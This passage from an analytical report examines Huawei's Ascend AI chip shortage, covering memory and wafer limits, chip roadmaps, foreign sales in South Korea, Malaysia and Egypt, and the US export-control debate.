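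Xu said the 950DT had performed very well in tests with model developers and predicted that many models would train on it from 2027. He added that the number would depend more on Huawei's supply than on its efforts to promote the chip.

#### An earlier launch does not mean more chips

Huawei also moved up the training version of its next chip, the 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Peddie adds that Huawei admitted at the same time that supply could not keep up.

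Launching the 960 earlier changes which chip Huawei makes, but it doesn't increase the supply of wafers or memory. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so the two will compete for the same production lines. Huawei therefore has to get most of the extra performance from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which use more silicon per processor.

The new chip also needs more memory. TechNode reports that a 960 SuperPoD has 4,096 chips and 1 petabyte of HBM, or about 244 gigabytes per chip. At that rate, five 96-gigabyte 950DTs use about as much memory as two 960s. Each 960 has about twice the computing power of a 950, so making two 960s instead of five 950DTs would reduce total computing power by about a fifth. If the 960 replaces the 144-gigabyte version instead, the memory for five 950DTs would supply about three 960s, which would raise total computing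 power by about a fifth even though Huawei would make fewer chips.

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, Tom's Hardware reports. At that rate, a wafer started on the day of Xu's remarks would become a processor in the middle of May 2027. For the 960DT to appear in the first quarter of 2027, SMIC must have started its wafers by the middle of 2026, using wafers that could have gone to 950s instead. Even if SMIC's suppliers responded to Xu's appeal immediately, customers would not see a difference until well into 2027.

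#### Better optical links

The 960 SuperPoD uses a new type of optical link called Hi-ONE. Huawei says 5,500 of these units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules, according to TechNode, or 48,000, according to 虎嗅网. Using Hi-ONE saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei also claims the system is available 99.8% of the time.

These links let a data centre run more processors on a fixed electricity supply, and they reduce the time a training job loses to broken connections. But Huawei still needs as many dies and as much memory for each processor.

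Huawei places the optical unit about 5 centimetres from the processor, an arrangement called near-packaged optics, while some competitors want to put it inside the processor's package. Xu said that when an optical unit fails in Huawei's design, the AI chip doesn't have to be thrown away with it. That could help when replacements are scarce, though it only saves chips that Huawei has already made. Liao said mass production of Hi-ONE would start soon, which was too late to help in 2026.

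### The 256,000-card cluster

The 256,000-card cluster that Huawei was setting up and testing in September equals about 31 full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, or about 17% of the 1.5 million processors in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

But the 17% figure understates how much of the supply the cluster would take, because the cluster is for training and would use the 950DT, the chip designed for that. Its 256,000 cards would be 80% of all the 950DTs in the estimate, and more than the entire supply of cards with Chinese HBM. At the quoted price they would cost about $9.5 billion, compared with the $12 billion Huawei expected from all its AI processors that year.

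Huawei is therefore unlikely to have had 256,000 950DTs running together in September, before volume supply had begun. Xu did not say how many cards Huawei had installed, who would own the cluster or where it was. "Deploying and testing" could mean that Huawei was testing the first few SuperPoDs of a cluster it planned to fill over the following year. Some of the cards could be 950PRs.

If completed, the cluster would match only about 130,000 H100s, at a ratio of two 950DTs to one H100. This assumes that Huawei's links and software use the hardware as well as Nvidia's do.

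### Supply in 2027 and Xu's forecast for 2029

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues do not estimate how many processors will be made in 2027, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If chips are finished five months after CXMT starts the wafers for their HBM, those finished in 2027 will use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. CXMT will start about 385,000 HBM wafers in that period if it expands steadily from one year-end figure to the next, nearly four times as many as for chips finished in 2026.

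After a small fall in Huawei's share, this would be enough for about 800,000 to 1 million 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. If Huawei used all of it for the 960 instead, it could make only 300,000 to 400,000 processors. These figures exclude the 950PR and any chips made with smuggled memory. They may be too low because they assume that yields do not improve, or too high because they assume that CXMT is on schedule, which Downing's report gives some reason to doubt.

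At the higher rate, Huawei would need three or four months to make enough cards for a 256,000-card cluster, compared with almost ten months at the 2026 rate. So 2027 should be noticeably better for Chinese companies that want to train models, especially if Huawei keeps making the 950DT after the 960DT arrives. Supply probably won't be enough for all of them, since six labs with clusters of the size Liao described would need 1.2 million cards.

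When a journalist asked how long Huawei would need to reach large and stable supply, Xu said he expected supply and demand to balance around 2029 worldwide and somewhat later in China. Huawei could give customers as many chips as they wanted only once the whole Chinese industry had reached that point, he said. He said nobody in the industry, in China or elsewhere, had prepared for such a surge in AI, and that makers of memory and optical modules could charge high prices because of severe shortages, not because their products were so good.

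Xu gave no figures to support the date, and his forecast of balance depends on demand as much as on supply. If AI companies cut their spending, the shortage could end earlier even without new factories. Xu had a reason to sound gloomy, because he was urging suppliers to expand. But as a seller he also had a reason not to exaggerate the shortage, because telling customers that they may have to wait more than three years could send some of them to Cambricon.

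The outlook for Chinese memory is compatible with his date. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, using only domestic HBM, could make chips equal to just under 1 million H100s in 2028. That would be about a million 960s, since each roughly matches an H100. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes far more memory and devotes 30% of its wafers to HBM, which would be enough for the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. Nearly all of that growth would come after 2028. Even then, Huawei would be well behind Nvidia, whose output in 2028 alone could approach 100 million H100 equivalents.

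## What the shortage means for foreign buyers and US export policy

Huawei kept looking for foreign customers after 17 September. By the end of November it was marketing Ascend in South Korea and renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad. During the same weeks the US government made American chips harder to buy for several countries that Huawei had courted. That gave those countries more reason to want an alternative, but Huawei had very little to sell them.

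### The South Korean launch

At a breakfast meeting for chief information officers in Seoul on 24 November, someone asked Winston Jiang, the head of Huawei Korea, when Ascend chips would arrive in the country. He replied only that sales were under way, according to 방 (2026), in *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파*. The Korean expression he used could mean that Huawei was closing deals or only pitching to customers. He did not mention a buyer or a delivery.

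Three days later, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported in *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, that Huawei had begun supplying the 950PR, the 950DT and the Atlas 950 system to South Korea. Much of the supporting detail, such as the distribution agreement, technical training and work on pricing, had already appeared in July in 정's *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (2026). The main new claim is that deliveries had started, but the iXBT.com article gives no customer or quantity.

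The 950DT is another reason for caution, because Huawei did not expect to have it in volume until around the turn of the year. Huawei may have delivered a few early units for testing, or it may have taken orders for later delivery. Either would fit Xu's statement that Huawei supplied small amounts abroad.

Huawei has existing Korean customers it could approach. Jiang said LG, Samsung and other large companies already used a considerable amount of Huawei's storage equipment. These companies could try a single Ascend server without adding a new supplier, but they would face legal risk under the US guidance on Ascend.

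### Malaysia, Egypt and Latin America

Malaysia had not announced a decision on its sovereign AI project by early December. At the end of November, iXBT.com reported that the country was still considering the 910C.

Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country. InternetUA's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government saw the choice of chip as purely commercial. That position will be hard to maintain, because Washington has named the 910C in a warning that, Stan notes, no government has yet publicly defied.

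Malaysia's order would be fairly small for Huawei. If Malaysia spent its entire $494 million on cards at September's price of about 110,000 yuan, it would get about 30,000, or 7% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. The real number would be well below that, because the budget also has to pay for the rest of the project. Malaysia's bigger problem is that Huawei was probably running out of memory for the 910C, so a government that signs a contract in 2027 might have to take a 950 instead.

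InternetUA reports that in early September Huawei was competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and that the Trump administration was working on a counterbid. This was before Xu spoke, so it does not indicate whether the shortage changed Huawei's offer. Huawei could win the contract and install relatively few Ascend chips at first, because a data centre also needs buildings, power systems and networks, which do not depend on SMIC or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

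In June, Huawei was only studying the Latin American idea, and its regional cloud chief would not give Patrick a timeline. Huawei might now be able to carry it out through its overseas cloud service, but TechNode does not list the countries where the service is available.

Xu did not name the few countries that already receive Ascend hardware, and neither did 凤凰网's *华为徐直军：昇腾950超节点国内都不够用 没计划全面出海* (2026), an October account of the same session. South Korea is the best candidate because there is at least a report of deliveries there, but it came ten weeks after Xu's remark, and he may have meant other countries.

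### The new US licence rule

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect three days later, according to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026). The US government wanted to close routes that it believes Chinese companies use to get chips they cannot buy directly.

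Nvidia then told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Financial Times report, said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. If that period began on 19 November, it will end on 17 February 2027.

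Huawei had already looked for Ascend customers in Malaysia and Thailand, and Xu had said it would make exceptions abroad for customers who could not buy what they needed. The rule may have left many more companies unable to buy what they needed, but it did not increase the number of chips Huawei could offer them.

Buying from Huawei has also become riskier, because a Malaysian data-centre operator that wants Nvidia servers now needs permission from the US agency that warned companies not to use Ascend chips. Ordering Ascend chips while its application is pending would be unwise. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale, 2026) argues that companies in Singapore and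 Malaysia are finding it harder to stay in both countries' technology ecosystems.

Most buyers will probably wait for a licence if they expect to get one. If BIS refuses many applications or leaves them unanswered for months, Huawei will look more attractive, even with a long delivery time.

### Small systems, rented computing or later chips

Huawei can serve some foreign customers without diverting much of its output. The table compares several possible commitments with its probable 2026 deliveries of roughly 1.2 million processors.

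| Possible supply abroad | Cards | Share of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-card server in each of 20 countries | 160 | 0.01% |
| One 1,024-card cluster | 1,024 | 0.09% |
| One full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 0.7% |
| Malaysia's whole budget spent on 910C cards | About 30,000 | 2.5% |
| A tenth of the year's output | 120,000 | 10% |

#### Demonstration systems

The first few systems Huawei sells in a country are probably worth much more to it than their price. Local engineers can learn to move models from Nvidia's software to Ascend, and Huawei can find out what breaks when they try. A distributor gets a working machine to show other customers. If a telecom carrier or a ministry runs the system for a year without serious trouble, Huawei also has a reference customer, which matters because few people outside China have used Ascend.

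These benefits shrink quickly as Huawei sells more cards abroad. Each card sold abroad is one that a Chinese customer has to wait for, and Huawei earns more on it only if the foreign buyer pays a higher price. Some Chinese customers also help Huawei beyond what they pay. DeepSeek, for example, has published software that makes Ascend easier for everyone to program, so a thousand cards at DeepSeek may help Huawei more than a thousand at a foreign ministry that only runs finished models.

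Exports also carry a political risk. Beijing has steered Chinese companies away from Nvidia, and they could reasonably complain if Huawei exported the chips they had been told to buy. Twenty small servers are unlikely to prompt complaints, but regular exports of 8,192-processor SuperPoDs might.

#### Huawei Cloud

Renting out computing power avoids part of this trade-off. At the same conference where Xu spoke, Huawei Cloud head Zhou Yuefeng announced that its Ascend 950 service would launch in China on 30 September and elsewhere on 30 November. Huawei had therefore already planned this overseas expansion when Xu ruled out a broad one, and it again put Chinese customers first.

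The service uses a cluster of 1,024 cards that can perform up to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). That figure is for FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI. The cluster is equivalent to about 500 Nvidia H100s, based on Epoch AI's ratio of two Ascend 950s to one H100. That is enough to train a modest model or adapt a larger one, but far too little for a frontier lab.

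Huawei says the service can keep a training job running for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, TechNode reports. If customers confirm this, it would address one of their main worries about unfamiliar hardware, that a long and expensive run will crash partway through.

When Huawei rents cards to a foreign customer, it can move them to a Chinese customer after the contract ends, and the foreign customer can test Ascend for a few weeks without buying the cards. But Chinese companies can't use those cards in the meantime, so renting makes the shortage easier to manage without reducing it.

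Jiang said that Huawei Cloud has data centres in 34 countries, but did not say which of them have Ascend 950s. A service that runs in China would not work for Malaysia's project, which has to keep its data in the country. Renting may not avoid the US guidance either, because BIS warned against using the named Ascend chips as well as buying them.

#### Later chips

Huawei could also wait to sell abroad until it has a better chip. The 960 is due in 2027, and a foreign customer would need only about half as many 960s as 950s. For 2028, Huawei plans the 970, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews.

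A better chip will be easier to sell abroad, but it will not give Huawei more chips to spare. The 960 will reach the market about five years after the H100, and not all foreign companies that need computing power in 2027 will wait for it. Once some have bought Nvidia systems and trained their staff on them, Huawei will have to persuade them to switch.

### Whether Nvidia and AMD still have to worry

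Tom's Hardware's claim that AMD and Nvidia "no longer have to worry" is mostly right for sales outside China over the next year or so.

If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, or 120,000 cards, and sold each for $37,000, the quoted price of the 950DT, it would bring in $4.4 billion. Even if Nvidia lost all those sales, it would lose only about 4% of the $107.6 billion its data-centre business took in during a single quarter. Nothing in Huawei's foreign sales so far suggests exports on that scale, and most of the cards it could have shipped were much cheaper.

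The alternatives to Ascend depend on the buyer's country. South Korea is not among the five countries in the November rule, so Korean companies can compare Huawei's offer with Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia plans to expand there with local chipmakers, according to iXBT.com. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had US approval for tens of thousands of top Nvidia processors by late 2025. Buyers in Malaysia or Thailand are in a worse position because the rule applies to advanced chips in general, so they cannot avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

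Other Chinese suppliers are not an easy substitute for Huawei either. Cambricon also had a shortage, and its more powerful chips carry much the same legal risk. Some customers may be able to rent American chips in a country where the new rule does not apply, but that would not suit a government that wants to keep its data in its own country.

Huawei's Ascend chips are more competitive than their raw computing power suggests. Industry analysts cited by the Associated Press consider the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 "by some measures". Memory is probably one of them, since the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. The H200 has about twice the computing power, but memory can matter more to customers that mainly run trained models.

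Small Huawei sales may hurt AMD more than Nvidia. Xu thought foreign customers chose Ascend partly because they wanted a second supplier, which is also a good reason to buy from AMD. A Korean company that splits its orders between Nvidia and Huawei might otherwise have split them between Nvidia and AMD. Both American companies could also have to cut prices slightly if customers use a quote from Huawei to bargain, even if those customers don't intend to buy from it.

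Xu expects the shortage to end eventually, and Huawei's supply of training chips could roughly triple in 2027. In the meantime, the shortage gives Nvidia and AMD more time to sign up foreign customers, if the US government lets them ship.

### The dispute over US export controls

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned on the 23rd of that month, has argued for years that export controls help Huawei. In the interview quoted by ABC News, he put national security first but said the United States should also "compete and grow our technology industry and maximize our exports". He pointed to China, where Nvidia dominated before the controls and now faces competitors he called "giants".

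His argument holds only if customers who can't buy American chips turn to Huawei instead of going without. Their money and their programmers' work must then make Ascend better, and Huawei must be able to use those gains to compete in other countries.

People who favour strict controls argue that Huawei cannot fill the gap Nvidia leaves because China lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and enough HBM, and the controls on both keep it that way. On this view, a customer that cannot buy an American chip will often get no chip, or a weaker one after a long wait. Some American officials had drawn a similar conclusion from Huawei's small offers in the Gulf in 2025.

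#### What Xu's statement supports

Xu's statement supports the second group's main point. Xu, Huawei's chairman, would like to sell abroad, but he said the company did not have enough chips even for China. That makes it difficult to argue that Huawei will replace every Nvidia server held back from Malaysia.

He did not say that American controls caused the shortage, but Epoch AI's figures offer some evidence of their effect. Huawei made about 800,000 processors in 2025, when it could still use foreign memory and Taiwanese dies, but had enough Chinese HBM for only about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. That comparison leaves out the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory, but it shows how much Huawei relied on foreign parts.

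A control's effect also depends on details such as when it starts. If the HBM rule had applied immediately, Samsung could not have shipped so much memory to China first, and the rule would have hurt Huawei sooner.

Huang's argument is stronger for China, though mostly as an explanation of what has already happened. According to ServerNews, the American ban on the H20 alarmed Chinese officials into pushing companies towards domestic chips. If that is right, the ban helped Huawei win customers, and the later permission to sell the H200 did not bring them back to Nvidia.

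#### An extra 100,000 H200s

The shortage changes the argument about selling US chips to China. If Washington and Beijing both allowed in another 100,000 H200s, for example, Huawei's sales would hardly fall, because it already sells every card it can make. Chinese companies would gain about as much computing power as they would from 200,000 950DTs.

While the shortage lasts, American chips would mostly add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei. Supporters of export controls object to that result. Huang could reply that Huawei would have to lower its prices and that some Chinese programmers would stay with Nvidia's software. Both effects are plausible, but smaller chipmakers such as Cambricon would probably lose orders before Huawei did.

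An Nvidia server sold to another country, such as Malaysia, adds to China's computing power only if a Chinese company rents it or someone smuggles it into China. US officials think this happens. The Straits Times mentions scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner that rents out computing power, over the possible illegal diversion of chips to China. The case for the November rule therefore depends more on how many chips leak and how well licences would stop them than on Huawei's production.

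#### Replies to the capacity argument

A shortage is a weak basis for permanent policy because it may end. The controls may help end it by giving Chinese memory makers a protected customer. Still, several years is a long time in AI, and supporters of controls can say they expected only a delay. But they cannot assume that restricting American sales will do as little harm in 2029 as it does in 2026.

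Beijing could also decide that some exports are worth more than the Chinese orders they displace. Even the largest possible Malaysian order would take only 2.5% of a year's output, so China could fill several such orders if it wanted to show that governments can do without American chips. Huawei lacks the capacity to take over the world market soon, but it could still win particular contracts in Egypt or Malaysia. The American counterbid in Egypt suggests that the Trump administration understands this.

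The hardest objection for supporters of export controls to answer is that Huawei's gains in China will help it everywhere. Its Chinese customers pay for new chips, find faults in its large systems and write software that a Korean or Brazilian company can use later. The shortage does not weaken this objection, because Huawei learns from every system it sells, wherever the buyer is. Supporters can answer that much of this would have happened anyway, because Beijing wanted a domestic supplier long before 2026. They can also say that would-be customers are of limited use to Huawei while it cannot make enough chips for them.

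#### Where the two sides could agree

These positions are partly about different goods, though much of the public argument treats them as opposites. Huang wants to sell finished chips, while the strongest evidence on the other side concerns chipmaking machines and memory. A government could keep both from China and still let companies sell processors freely in South Korea, the Gulf and South-east Asia. Huawei's shortage is an argument for selling there quickly, before Huawei has more chips to offer.

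The obstacle is diversion. If Washington cannot tell whether a server in Johor or Bangkok is working for a Chinese company, it has to choose between letting some computing power reach China and leaving honest customers without chips. In November it moved towards the second option, and lawmakers were trying to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen. The effect on customers depends on how long licences take. The 90 days for cloud providers end in the same quarter in which Huawei plans to launch the 960DT and should have begun to supply the 950DT in volume. A customer still waiting for Nvidia servers then would have a somewhat better chance of getting Huawei hardware than in September.
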